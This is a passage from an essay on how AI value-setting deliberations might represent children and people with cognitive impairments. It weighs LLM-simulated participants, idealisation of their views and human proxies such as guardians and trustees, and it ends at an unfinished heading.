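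Richer descriptions helped a little, but not enough to change that result. The model did better on questions about support for policies, which AI values often involve, but it still recovered only about a quarter of *b*. Training two models on people's answers made them recover less of *b*, although it made one model's answers more varied. That is a warning for Leike's scheme, which relies on recordings and background texts. A person's upbringing and politics may be poor predictors of what they think of a chatbot that pretends to be human, so researchers should ask them directly.

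One fair defense of simulation is that a mini-public needs the range of views among ten-year-olds, not the exact view of one child. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) likewise argue that the right test depends on the use. They simulated adults from a European survey about AI. Some models preserved many of the differences between age and education groups on broad attitudes, but the models had particular trouble with answers about concrete uses of AI at work. The simulated range of views is also often too narrow. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the simulated answers varied only about half to two-thirds as much as the real ones. A panel of simulated children could therefore look united when real children would disagree.

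### Drifting in discussion

A simulated participant who starts with the right opinion may not keep it. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 played a Republican, a Democrat and a default participant with no party, whose views represented the model's own leaning. The researchers repeatedly asked each participant to rate its views from 0 to 10. When the default participant leaned strongly to one side, the partisan on the other side moved towards that position, even when the default participant wasn't in the debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that simulated Republicans consistently moved towards the Democrats' positions, while Democrats and neutral participants mostly kept their own.

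*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared real citizens' assemblies with 1,980 simulated discussions, each with five participants, on 12 topics those assemblies had discussed. Participants rated statements about the issue and ranked policies before and after the discussion. The simulated groups started with only about a third of the real groups' diversity of opinion (6.5 against 18.8 on the study's measure of distance between participants). During discussion, real participants' views moved closer together, while simulated participants' views moved slightly apart. Yet the simulated discussions scored almost as well as real ones for respect and justification, so a designer who checked only those qualities would miss these differences.

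Giving the simulated participants different characters didn't solve the problem. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner based the characters on groups of real survey answers, which made the starting opinions more diverse than in the real assemblies. During the discussion, the simulated participants came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people in the real assemblies converged more on the policies. The pilot was small, but it suggests that accurate opening opinions don't guarantee a realistic discussion.

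This study and the debate studies did not simulate children. If the same drift affects them, a simulated seven-year-old who wants to save the dogs will gradually adopt the answer the model gives without a persona, and the transcript will look as if someone persuaded her. A designer can check for this drift by having her discuss the question with participants who give no relevant arguments. If her opinion still changes, only her opening statement is worth keeping.

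### Tests before the simulation counts

The main test of a simulated participant is whether it can predict a real person's answers that researchers withheld from it. *StudentSim* (2026) trained each simulated learner on one real learner's records and scored it on that learner's other records. A study of AI values could ask 60 ten-year-olds 20 questions each, give the model each child's answers to 15 of them, and test how well it predicts the other five. Researchers should also ask some of the children the same questions again a few weeks later, because a simulation can't be expected to match a child's answers more closely than the child's own second set does.

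The simulation also has to predict children's answers better than adults' answers do. If researchers have already asked real children a question, they can use the average answer and don't need a model. If nobody has asked children, the simplest substitute is to ask adults. Researchers can use the hidden questions to test whether the simulation improves on that. If simulated ten-year-olds predict real ten-year-olds' answers no better than real adults do, the simulation has no advantage over asking adults, even if it sounds like a child.

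A simulated participant, like a person who answers by choosing pictures, also needs to be given the options in different orders. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers depend on how the options are ordered and labelled.

Testers should probe for adult knowledge late in a long conversation, because Xu and colleagues found more failures there. A tester might ask a simulated six-year-old how the company makes money from the chatbot, or whether a rule about secrets should have exceptions. Some real six-year-olds will also give adult answers, so the tester should ask real children the same questions and compare how often each group does so. The tester should also check whether the simulated child fails to understand things that most children of that age find easy.

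Self-advocates, disabled people who speak publicly for themselves, should review any simulated participant with their disability. The designer can read the conversation aloud or provide an easy-read version, then ask what the character would never say and what is missing. Reviewers need pay and the power to reject the character. Otherwise, the company can use their names to endorse something they disliked. A self-advocate who speaks fluently can't confirm that a simulation of someone who has never spoken is accurate. That person's family and carers may be able to say whether the simulation fits how the person behaves, but nobody can confirm the sentences it attributes to them.

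Before seeing any results, the designer should write down what would make them abandon the simulation. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, sets out three options, depending on the evidence from real people: trust the simulation, correct it or abandon it. Correction makes sense when the error is consistent. If simulated teenagers rate their trust in chatbots about ten points too high on every question that real teenagers have answered, it is reasonable to subtract ten points from their ratings on a similar question. If their ratings are ten points too high on one question and fifteen too low on the next, the designer has no consistent error to correct for.

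The designer should abandon the simulation if it does no better than the adults' answers, if it shows adult knowledge much more often than real children do, or if the reviewers reject it. Failure on one topic needn't rule out another, so a simulated ten-year-old might remain usable for questions about homework but not about privacy. A rejected simulation may still help designers examine their own assumptions. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) takes this approach with an editable model of how a neurodivergent person might use an interface, and its developers don't treat the model as anyone's testimony.

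The rule applies to newborns and people with radical cognitive limitation before anyone writes a prompt, because they have never given an answer that researchers could hold out.

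## How far to idealise a child or a person with a cognitive impairment

It is a fault if a simulated child shows adult knowledge by accident, but some designers would add that knowledge on purpose to learn what people would choose if they understood the question better. Idealising most adults in this way means correcting some mistakes and allowing more time to think, while for a small child or an adult with a severe cognitive impairment it can mean inventing most of the simulated person's mind.

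### From a four-year-old to an adult in three steps

Suppose Nora is four and has a talking bear that runs on a language model. Participants in the deliberation have to decide whether such toys may tell children "I love you". Nora says "Bear loves me" and wants Bear to keep saying it.

The Arbital article on coherent extrapolated volition lists three ways to idealise a person: give them more knowledge, let them consider more arguments, and improve their self-knowledge and self-control. The designer first teaches Nora, who is four, that Bear is a program and that a company earns money when she keeps talking to Bear. For her to understand this, the designer also has to teach her what a program and a company are, and why someone might pretend to be fond of her. Next she considers arguments about honesty and loneliness, and learns to weigh comfort tonight against harm in ten years. Finally she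 realises that she clings to Bear because her mother works nights. The idealised Nora can debate with anyone, but she no longer believes in Bear, and hardly anything she says comes from being four.

If the designer skips these steps, Nora remains a child but can't do what the procedure requires. She can say that she wants Bear, but she can't give a view on what toy companies may do or revise it after hearing a reply she doesn't understand. Stopping halfway might produce someone with a ten-year-old's reasoning and a four-year-old's attachments, and no real child is like that either.

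Some questions avoid the dilemma. If Nora looks for biscuits in a cupboard that contains bleach, anyone can say what she would want if she knew. Yudkowsky calls this a short-distance extrapolation, and uses "long distance" for results that the present person would find "blankly incomprehensible". The question of how loud Bear should be is close to the cupboard case, but the question of whether companies should publish their models' weights is very far from it.

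### Which adult speaks for the child

Even a designer who accepts full idealisation has to decide which adult Nora becomes. Suppose her parents raise her in a strict religious community, and at thirty she thinks no machine should imitate a person. In another upbringing, her parents are engineers, and she thinks a loving bear is harmless if children learn how it works. In a third, her mother dies, Bear is the only companion she keeps through four foster homes, and she would fight anyone who tried to silence it. Nora could become any of these women, and they may still disagree even with the same facts and plenty of time to think.

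The designer could choose the adult the child is most likely to become. That adult will usually have values like her parents', so parents would get extra copies of their own views. A couple with four children would in effect have six voices, while a childless couple would have two. Averaging the possible adults is no better, since it might produce something none of them wants, such as a bear that says "I love you" on alternate days.

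It is more defensible to keep only the judgments shared by every adult Nora could become. This would probably forbid Bear from using her affection to sell her things, but leave open whether it may say that it loves her. Yudkowsky treats "spread", his word for cases in which a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable, in a similar way. Where the outcome depends on decisions people haven't made yet, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide.

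The agreement still depends on which upbringings the designer thought of, and on the decision itself. If all toys are allowed to profess love, most children will grow up with such toys, and most of the adults they become will find them normal. The procedure would then rely on opinions it had helped to create.

### The right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some adult rights in trust. A two-month-old can't walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate in advance her right to do so. Feinberg thought adults should likewise not make a child's important life choices before she can make them herself.

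This works well as a limit on what a deliberation may decide. If companion toys kept children from learning to make friends, or companies sold recordings of children's secrets to their future employers, Nora would have lost something whatever kind of adult she became. The designer can therefore reject these policies without knowing what kind of adult she will be.

The right to an open future doesn't help the designer choose between the adults Nora could become. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, notes that an upbringing affects a child's preferences as well as her capacities, skills and options. Adults have no right against fair influence on their preferences, so shaping a child's preferences can't violate such a right in advance. Yet the possible Noras differ mainly in their preferences. Feinberg suggested following a child's natural inclinations from the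 earliest age. Millum replies that a shy child can benefit from practising social skills, and that most people would criticise parents who left a child's moral character to develop by itself. Nora's natural inclination to love Bear therefore doesn't settle whether Bear should encourage her.

Feinberg sometimes wrote as if children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. Millum tests this with a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. A father who refuses the sect's offer to baptise his baby daughter closes off an option for her, but he hardly violates her rights. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but somebody must then decide what range is reasonable, which is the kind of question the deliberation was supposed to answer. *No right to an open future* goes further and argues that the child's interests and other, less disputed rights already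 cover everything useful in the right to an open future.

### Whether a young child has a view to improve

In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro thinks that children's bad choices, the usual justification for adult authority, can't be the basic one, because adults may refuse literacy lessons or life-saving treatment even when this is unwise. Howard Cohen, who argued for equal rights for children, concluded that children should have advisers, much as adults have lawyers, and should be free to refuse their help. Schapiro answers that a young child's choices, good or bad, are not yet fully her own. The child causes her actions, but she hasn't yet formed a standpoint from which to accept some of her impulses and reject others.

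If Cohen is right, Nora lacks information and advice, and the designer can idealise her by supplying both without replacing her. If Schapiro is right, extra information won't reveal Nora's considered view, because she hasn't yet become someone who has one, and the idealised view will instead reflect the designer's idea of good reasoning.

Schapiro would treat the child's words as consultative, which means adults must take them into account but keep the final decision. In one of her examples, a father lets his two-year-old choose her pyjamas, but insists on warm ones if the night is cold. His authority depends on protecting her interests, helping her become independent, and giving reasons based on principles she could one day adopt as her own.

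Schapiro's account fits Nora better than it fits a 15-year-old, who may have a firmer standpoint than some adults. In earlier work, Schapiro described children's play as a way of trying on selves. *What is a child*, on the website of the philosophy-in-schools organisation PLATO, objects that this doesn't describe most children over ten, and that many adults are still searching for themselves. Schapiro's account is also of limited use for someone who will never become independent, because it justifies adult authority partly as a way of helping children outgrow it.

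### Later consent

Another approach is to ask whether the child, once grown, would approve of what others did to her. Philosophers such as Rosemary Carter have used later consent to justify interfering with people for their own good. This approach works for tooth-brushing, because almost any adult Nora might become would be glad that somebody made her do it.

Appealing to later approval fails when the treatment produces the approval. A woman who grew up with Bear may thank the company for it, just as one who grew up without Bear may thank her parents. Ebels-Duggan argues in *Featured Philosop-her* that Amish parents, whose Christian community restricts modern technology and schooling, succeed only if their children come to live by Amish values of their own accord. An adult can therefore sincerely approve of an upbringing that Feinberg would call closed.

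Adults also misjudge their own childhoods. Chwang, who defends later consent, notes that people give it more readily because nostalgia removes the unpleasant parts from their memories, and because some adults dismiss children's suffering, including their own, as unimportant. A designer could partly correct for this by simulating adults who grew up with the treatment and adults who grew up without it, and counting the consent only if both approve. But consent still leaves out what the treatment was like at the time. An adult may be glad that her parents took the bear away, although she cried for a month afterwards.

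### Imagining a lifelong impairment away

Daniel is forty and has a severe intellectual disability. He has never spoken, loves swimming and his sister's singing, and hates sudden noise. With Nora, the designer can at least study how children usually develop. Daniel was never going to be able to discuss AI policy, so idealising him means imagining him cured and asking that imagined man to speak for him.

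Idealising away a cognitive impairment treats it as a mistake, like a false belief, and families disagree about whether they would want to correct it. In *A "Cure" for Down Syndrome* (2014), Inglis, Lohn and colleagues asked Canadian parents whether they would cure their child of Down's syndrome if they could. Of these parents, 41% said yes, 27% said no, and the rest were unsure.

Idealisation would take anyone, even a professor, far beyond their real self, because no living person knows every relevant fact or can consider every argument. People who want to extrapolate animals as well as humans rely on this point, and it does show that the procedure doesn't single Daniel out. But Daniel, unlike the professor, has no opinions about honesty, privacy and work for idealisation to revise, so almost everything his idealised version says about chatbots comes from the process that improved him. A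 designer could test this by idealising Daniel and several people with similar impairments, removing the names, and asking their families to match each simulated participant to the real person. If the families do no better than chance, the process has supplied the participants' views.

The same defenders argue that enhancement can preserve a person's identity. They note that the procedure changes only a model, so the real Daniel doesn't cease to exist. If someone did enhance Daniel himself, whether he survived would depend on what a person is. If a person is a living organism, he survives as long as his body keeps functioning. If a person is a continuing psychology, he can survive if the changes meet the conditions Nick Bostrom set out in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). The changes should be gradual and add abilities without removing old ones. The person should keep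 their memories, many of their basic desires and their close relationships, choose each step freely and competently, and be able to fit the changes into their life story. For beings who can't make such choices, the defenders require instead that the process not undermine their control over their lives.

Ordinary growing up breaks several of these conditions. Nora will forget nearly everything that happened before she was four and lose most of her present desires, without choosing any of this, yet she will still be the same person. The defenders are probably right that identity can survive great change. But being the same person doesn't make the idealised version a good representative. The adults Nora could become are all the same person as the four-year-old, and they disagree with each other. A man of fifty is the same person as he was at fifteen, but few teenagers would choose their fifty-year-old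 selves to represent them at a school meeting. An enhanced Daniel might keep his memories and his relationship with his sister and still argue for things that the real Daniel will never care about.

### When the improved self looks down on the actual life

Some philosophers define a person's good as whatever a fully informed version of that person would want for them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel objected that this ideal adviser might regard the actual person's life much as most people regard life after a severe brain injury, and might even conclude that the person would be better off dead. An idealised Daniel who has just discovered novels and politics might similarly see little value in the actual Daniel's afternoons in the swimming pool.

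In Peter Railton's version of the theory, the adviser considers what it would want if it were about to return to the actual person's position. This gives the idealised Daniel a reason to care about the pool, but he may still dread going back. A reader's comment beneath the Arbital article suggests instead limiting the idealised self to knowledge and skills the actual person could gain with enough time and resources. The idealised self would then see the actual person as misinformed and would have no reason to despair. This works quite well for Nora, who will gain most of those skills anyway, but for Daniel the limited idealisation either changes almost nothing or brings back the imagined cure.

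The worry is realistic because disabled people often rate their own lives more highly than outsiders expect. Skotko, Levine and Goldstein (*Self-perceptions from People with Down Syndrome*, 2011) surveyed 284 people aged 12 or over, and nearly 99% said they were happy with their lives. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through Down's syndrome organisations and some people with intellectual disabilities say yes to please the questioner. The survey also couldn't include anyone like Daniel. But an ideal adviser who pitied all these people would contradict nearly everyone who answered. Designers who use such an adviser should ask it what would improve Daniel's day, and never whether his life is worth living.

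### Which self to idealise in dementia

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as the pleasure of a meal. Critical interests concern living the kind of life one thinks good, such as an honest or independent one. He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagined that Margo had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He argued that others should respect the document, because the earlier Margo could judge what would make her whole life go well and the present Margo could not.

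Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life a day at a time and have no plan for the whole. People who write instructions in advance usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't reconsider once they have it. Dementia may change someone so much that the earlier person is deciding for somebody else. Dresser would protect the contented woman who exists now.

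Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that Dworkin underestimated many people with dementia. They may no longer see their lives as a whole, but they can still value things, which is more than wanting them. People who value something think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel proud or ashamed of how well they live up to it. Dr B, one of Jaworska's examples, was a retired scientist with Alzheimer's disease who took pride in helping a researcher and dismissed his day centre's activities as "filler". Someone like him needs others to help him act on his current values rather than replace them with his old ones.

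The woman in the earlier example guarded her privacy all her life and now enjoys a device that listens to her all day. Dworkin's argument supports removing the device, and Dresser's supports letting her keep it. Jaworska would ask whether the woman merely likes the voice or values what the device does for her, for example because she is proud of managing without a nurse.

A designer who fully idealises the woman sides with Dworkin in this dispute, even if the designer thinks this only adds information. With her memory and reasoning restored, the simulated participant will largely be the woman she was before, with her old love of privacy.

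A compromise is possible here because the woman's earlier and present selves care about different parts of the arrangement. The voice comforts her now, and she would feel its loss. She doesn't notice who hears the recordings, but her earlier self would have minded very much. She could therefore keep the device as long as no recording leaves the house. Such a compromise won't help when the two selves want opposite things about the same matter, as in Margo's case. There, Dresser's point about people who can't reconsider seems stronger, at least while the person is content.

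### Three designs compared

With full idealisation, everyone can answer arguments and bargain, so nobody depends on the others' kindness. But the designer can no longer claim that Nora's simulated participant expresses a child's view or that Daniel's expresses Daniel's own. Yudkowsky suggests that it is safer to give selves so far removed from the real person a strong power to warn against something and much less power to demand it. For example, a designer could simulate many adult Noras with very different upbringings and allow them only to object. None of them would speak for the four-year-old, but if nearly all of them regretted a policy, that would be a good reason to reconsider it.

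A more modest design adds information but holds the person's concerns fixed. A concern is what matters to someone, as distinct from their beliefs about how to get it. Nora's concern is that Bear should stay and comfort her at night. If the designer adds the fact that the company can switch Bear off when Bear stops making money, her simulated participant will ask for a rule against that, which adults discussing honesty might never have considered. This design leaves out moral growth, so a concern that rests on a confusion will stay as it is. The result also depends on how someone describes the concern. "Nora wants Bear" is a reason to keep the toy running, while "Nora wants comfort" would allow a grandmother to replace it. The designer should run the simulation with both descriptions and see whether the result changes.

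The third design doesn't idealise the person at all. The adult participants receive Nora's own words, or a record of what Daniel does when a machine speaks to him, and they can't adopt a policy until they have responded to this evidence. If they decide that Bear may not tell Nora it loves her, they have to give a reason that someone could later explain to her. This follows Schapiro's idea of a consultative voice, and nobody attributes to Nora views she hasn't expressed. But she can't reply, bargain or vote, and the adults may write a polite answer and do what they had planned anyway. The design also misses any concern that nobody recorded.

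The third design is the best default for babies, for children as young as Nora and for people like Daniel, because the other designs would require the designer to invent too much. Adding information is reasonable for a ten-year-old or an adult with a mild intellectual disability, since researchers can explain the same facts to real people and check whether their opinions change as they did in the simulation. It can also work in early or moderate dementia, if the designer keeps the person's current values fixed and consults their earlier values on matters they no longer notice.

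## Appointing a parent, guardian or advocate to speak

If the adults in a deliberation only read a record of what Nora says or what Daniel does, nobody is responsible for objecting when they misread it. A proxy, such as Nora's mother or Daniel's sister, would have that job, and could also answer questions and point out when a proposed rule ignores the record. The drawback is that the proxy's own opinions then affect how Nora or Daniel is represented.

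### Guardians who vote

Philosophers have argued about such proxies mainly in connection with elections and juries. In *The Capabilities of People with Cognitive Disabilities* (2009), Martha Nussbaum proposed that guardians should vote and serve on juries for citizens who cannot. *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, by Wasserman and McMahan, quotes her on the citizens whom the law now leaves out: "They do not count. Their interests are not weighed in the balance." Guardians already look after such people's property and contracts, and she wanted to extend the role to politics.

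The role of Nussbaum's guardians would depend on the person's needs. Someone who reads poorly or has severe anxiety may need only a more accessible polling station. Someone whose speech only a few trusted people understand needs one of them to communicate a choice that person has already made. The guardian decides, in the person's interests, only when the person cannot form or communicate a coherent view.

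Even a conscientious guardian may not know what a person's interests require. Khorasanee and Carter, in *Supported Voting*, imagine one guardian backing a party that promises more money for disability services, and another backing tax cuts because growth would help everyone. A third likes the services but doesn't trust the party to manage the money. All three can say they voted in the person's interests. A guardian whom nobody checks may also use the person's vote as a second vote for their own interests. Guardians would disagree in the same way if they had to decide whether home assistants may record people with severe disabilities, since some would put safety first and others privacy.

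### Two objections to Nussbaum

Wasserman and McMahan accept helping most people with cognitive impairments to vote. They object to Nussbaum's plan to have someone vote on behalf of people with radical cognitive limitation, first because it is inconsistent with how we treat children. Nearly everyone thinks babies have full moral status, yet no country appoints someone to vote for them. A 12-year-old seems to have a better claim to a vote than a radically limited adult, because she has a more developed mind, arguably has more at stake, and could learn from the experience. So refusing the adult a vote does not insult the adult's dignity if refusing the child one does not insult hers.

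Nussbaum's defenders might say that parents already represent their children when they vote. But by that reasoning, parents could also represent disabled adults, who would need a formal guardian only once their parents had died or could no longer represent them. Her defenders might also say that children will get to vote later, but nobody would tell 30-year-olds that they must wait until they are 50 to vote.

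Animals raise the same difficulty, since wolves would benefit if somebody could vote on their behalf against politicians who support shooting them from helicopters. Nussbaum rests her case on human dignity, but Wasserman and McMahan reply that appealing to dignity is not an argument until someone explains what that dignity is based on.

This objection assumes that we are right to exclude children. Wasserman and McMahan admit that a universal practice can still be unjust. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *Give Parents the Vote*, would change how we exclude children from voting because they think children's interests don't count proportionally at the polls. Anyone who agrees can accept the comparison with children and conclude that both groups need representatives.

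The second objection is that the proposal is incoherent, and it doesn't depend on how we treat children. A vote expresses a decision, and a person without practical reason can't make that decision or approve one made by somebody else. Her guardian can therefore vote in her interests but can't exercise her right to vote. Nussbaum had argued that any reason for excluding such people would also exclude docile voters and those who know nothing about the candidates. Wasserman and McMahan answer that those voters can still vote, even if they do it badly, while a radically limited person can't. An ordinary voter is also free to back a charming candidate who will harm her, but a guardian who cast such a vote for his ward would fail in his duty.

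The difficulty is plainer in jury service. Jurors swear to put their own interests aside, so a guardian serving in place of a disabled woman can't represent her interests. He can't represent her way of judging evidence either. If loud voices upset her, a guardian who distrusted loud witnesses for her sake would be a bad juror. He could tell the other jurors how often people mock or mistreat someone like her, but he would be describing what he has seen as a carer. Nussbaum accepted that guardians would use their own judgement and that there was no point in bringing the disabled person into the jury room, but she still wanted that person's name in the jury pool. Wasserman and McMahan call the arrangement a charade and think it more respectful to summon the next person on the list.

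Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) want trustees to represent people who can't assess or advance their own interests, and they openly call this exclusion from the vote. They accept some possible stigma because they think these people's interests would fare worse if they merely went through the motions of voting. They also see no need for one trustee to cover every subject. Parents usually know what is good for their child in the short term, but have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests.

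### What changes in a deliberation

The charge of incoherence is much weaker when a proxy speaks under her own name. If Daniel's sister says "he leaves the room when the speaker talks", she isn't presenting her statement as his act. Participants in a deliberation can also talk about their interests and experience, whereas a juror must set these aside or can offer them only as his own.

The charge applies again if the deliberation ends in a ballot and the software records a vote by Daniel, or if the company announces that people with profound disabilities "took part". The designer can avoid it in both cases by describing the sister as Brighouse and Fleurbaey would, as a trustee for someone the procedure excludes.

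A designer can answer most of the charge of inconsistency by appointing proxies for children as well as for disabled adults. Animals remain a problem because dogs have interests too, so someone who appoints a proxy for Daniel only because he has interests must either appoint one for dogs or explain why they should be treated differently.

Wasserman and McMahan also ask what would happen if a court summoned a guardian and the disabled person to the same jury. The guardian might vote to acquit as himself and to convict on her behalf. A simulation can easily give one person both roles. In a scheme like Leike's, one copy of the model could use the sister's background text to speak for her, while another used the same text, plus notes about Daniel, to speak for him. But both copies would draw on her upbringing and politics, so her outlook would enter the discussion twice. If they agree on every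 question, the designer should suspect that the second copy isn't representing Daniel.

### A trustee who works like a prosthesis

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers wanted trustees to protect the interests of people with cognitive disabilities and also help each person form a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what makes that person's own life go well. Everyone thinks with the help of notebooks, reminders and other people. A trustee's reasoning can do some or all of a person's thinking, much as a prosthetic leg does some of the work of a missing leg. Francis and Silvers insist that the person must be the "sole inspiration" for the result and that the trustee's personality must not influence it.

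A trustee working with Daniel might notice over several months that he swims longest when the pool is nearly empty and covers his ears when a machine speaks. She might guess that he values calm, test this by offering him alternatives, and revise the guess if he reacts unexpectedly. She could then argue in the deliberation that AI home assistants should stay silent until somebody speaks to them.

Wasserman and McMahan reply that a suit is the tailor's work, however well it fits the wearer. Daniel may show where it pinches, but they don't think that makes him its co-creator. They add that an attentive dog owner could construct an equally detailed account of what their dog likes.

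Khorasanee and Carter answer that a customer also chooses the fabric, the buttons and the pockets. This is a good reply for customers who can choose. Khorasanee and Carter concede that some people probably can't respond to any prompt, and allow that the kind of guardian Nussbaum describes may suit them. Wasserman and McMahan accept that people with mild or moderate limitations can make assisted decisions. The two sides therefore disagree about people like Daniel, who has strong reactions but has never chosen between policies.

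McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, think a trustee should not aim to act as a prosthesis, even for people who could be helped by one. People often ask a friend for advice because they trust the friend's judgement, so a trustee who suppresses her own judgement may be less useful. McCarthy and Howard compare a good trustee to an octopus's arm, which explores with some independence while the animal keeps overall control.

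McCarthy and Howard want to prevent domination, in which a trustee has the power to commit someone to a decision that ignores how that person sees the world. They count a decision as endorsed by the person under three conditions. The trustee must be able to justify it publicly in terms of the person's own attitudes. The person must have had a chance to contest both the decision and the trustee, and there must be nothing the person does that could be interpreted as an objection. The person should also have regular opportunities to confirm or reject the trustee, without having to give reasons for a rejection.

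None of this works for newborns or people with radical cognitive limitation. A baby never objects to a company's data policy, so the absence of an objection means nothing. But because it is hard to tell who is radically limited, a trustee should try to work with an adult before concluding that they can't work together.

The account is plausible for toddlers, and for adults with definite preferences but little language, when the question is about something they can experience. Daniel's trustee can switch on a home assistant for a week, try a quieter voice, and watch what he does. She can't do this with a rule about publishing model weights, so any view of it she attributes to him will be her own.

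Francis and Silvers's account fits best where people can form a view with help. Khorasanee and Carter describe three ways an aide could help. An expert aide explains the options and connects them with things the person already cares about, such as music or animals. A Socratic aide mostly asks questions, which may suit someone who has firm preferences but struggles to weigh them against each other. A deliberative aide argues back to find out which opinions the person holds on to, without trying to win.

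Khorasanee and Carter recommend the deliberative approach for some people with Alzheimer's disease, because the aide can keep reminding them of the choices while listening for long-held values. Wasserman and McMahan object much less in such cases, since a surrogate who follows someone's earlier instructions can be carrying out that person's will. The philosopher James Nelson has suggested that such instructions are part of the person's "extended mind". But if the old instructions conflict with what the person now enjoys, the aide still has to choose between them.

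### The case against speaking for others

In 1988 a group of Native writers at a feminist book fair in Montreal asked Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, to stop writing first-person stories as a Native woman. She agreed. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, notes that nobody questioned Cameron's intentions. The writers objected because her books made it harder for Native authors to be heard.

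The philosopher Alcoff bases her argument on two claims. The first is that a speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what she says, so she can't assume she can set that position aside. The second is that when privileged people speak for less privileged people, they have often made those people's oppression worse. A simulated participant that begins "as a man with Down's syndrome" is closer to what Cameron did than a proxy is, because a proxy doesn't pretend to be the person represented. But both claims also apply to proxies.

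Having someone's permission to speak for them helps only a little. When Alcoff asked her partner to speak for her in a hospital delivery room, her partner still had to interpret what she wanted. Alcoff had at least chosen her speaker, but people who are spoken for seldom have the power to appoint a representative or control what the representative does.

She doesn't conclude that privileged people should keep quiet. She describes a well-known theorist who had agreed to lecture on the politics of postmodernism, but announced that as a white man he couldn't speak from feminist or postcolonial perspectives and talked about architecture instead. This kind of silence leaves existing power in place. If nobody speaks for Daniel, the company will still decide how its home assistant behaves.

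Alcoff would rather people spoke with others than for them, but she thinks speaking for them is sometimes the best option. Her main example is Rigoberta Menchú, a Quiché activist from Guatemala who claimed to speak for all the country's Indian communities, although their languages and customs differed from her own. Her account of the massacres there helped to raise money and put pressure on the Guatemalan and US governments. Landowners and the government had often paid translators to mistranslate the Quiché, and Menchú learned Spanish so that her people would no longer need outsiders to represent them. A teenager or a woman with Down's syndrome can likewise take over from a proxy if given time and support. Daniel can't, so he depends on his proxy to act carefully. According to MIT's lecture notes *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), Alcoff asks people who speak for others to examine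 why they want to speak and how their position affects what they say, to accept responsibility for their words, and to consider the probable or actual effects of those words.

Disabled people reached similar conclusions through experience. For much of the twentieth century, doctors, parents and charities spoke for them. At a 1980 congress in Winnipeg, Rehabilitation International rejected a proposal to give disabled people half the places in its delegations, and disabled delegates responded by founding Disabled Peoples' International. In South Africa in 1993, the American activist James Charlton learned the slogan "nothing about us without us" from two disability leaders, who had heard it from an Eastern European at a conference. He made it the title of a book in 1998, and disabled people's organisations later used it in the negotiations over the UN convention.

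The slogan "Nothing about us without us" calls for including disabled people in decisions that affect them. It gives less guidance on how to represent someone who can't take part, and a speaker with a different disability may not count as "us" for that person. Salkin's *Speaking for Others* gives a more exact rule for informal representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected them. If oppressors excused their treatment of a group by saying it couldn't govern itself, there is a strong presumption against outsiders speaking for it without deferring to its members. An outsider can overcome this presumption only with the group's authorisation and by staying in conversation with its members.

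Adults with intellectual disabilities are one such group, and many of them can authorise a representative and dismiss a bad one. People with radical cognitive limitation can't, so a strict reading would leave them with no speaker, which seems worse than having an imperfect proxy.

Salkin also holds that representatives need a group's authorisation before they can make concessions on its behalf, which suggests a limit on the proxy's power. Daniel's proxy should be free to give evidence and object, but shouldn't trade his quiet bedroom for progress on some other question. The other participants may overrule the proxy if they give reasons, but they can't say that Daniel agreed.

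### Who speaks for autistic people

In 2009 Autism Speaks, an American charity founded by the grandparents of an autistic boy, released a short film in which a sinister voice speaks as autism and threatens to destroy parents' marriages. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, run by autistic people, organised protests, and the charity removed the film from its website. In the wider dispute, many parents wanted research into causes and cures, while many self-advocates saw autism as part of who they were and wanted acceptance and practical support.

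Parents reply that the self-advocates may have little in common with their children apart from the diagnosis. An adult who lives alone and writes articles may not know what is good for a man who has never spoken and needs care day and night. Amy Lutz, who has an autistic child, wrote in an article for Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2020) that the battles are ultimately about who decides for people with severe autism who can't speak for themselves. She put the lifetime cost of their care at $2.4 million or more per person.

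Lutz worked with Matthew McCoy, Emily Liu and Dominic Sisti on *Ethical Advocacy Across the Autism Spectrum* (2020), which uses the term "partial representation" for the fault of an organisation that claims to represent a whole group but engages properly with only some of its members. Groups led by parents and groups led by self-advocates can both do this. *Additional Challenges to fair representation*, a reply by an autistic author, accepts the article's remedies but warns of further obstacles.

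Elster and Parsi (2020), in *Like Autism, Representation Falls on a Spectrum*, point out that no single set of interests represents everyone in the autism community. According to Bioethics Today's *Meaningful Fissures*, parents and self-advocates have different agendas partly because they have different experiences of autism. If so, a designer who uses one proxy for "autistic people" will lose information.

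Suppose participants are discussing AI tutors that train autistic children to make eye contact. A self-advocate can say what years of such training felt like, which a parent who isn't autistic can't know. The mother of a boy who runs into traffic may care far more about whether an AI system could warn her in time. Both should speak, and each should say which people they know about. A self-advocate's objection should count heavily against the training, but it isn't a reason to drop the warning system.

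### Three possible instructions

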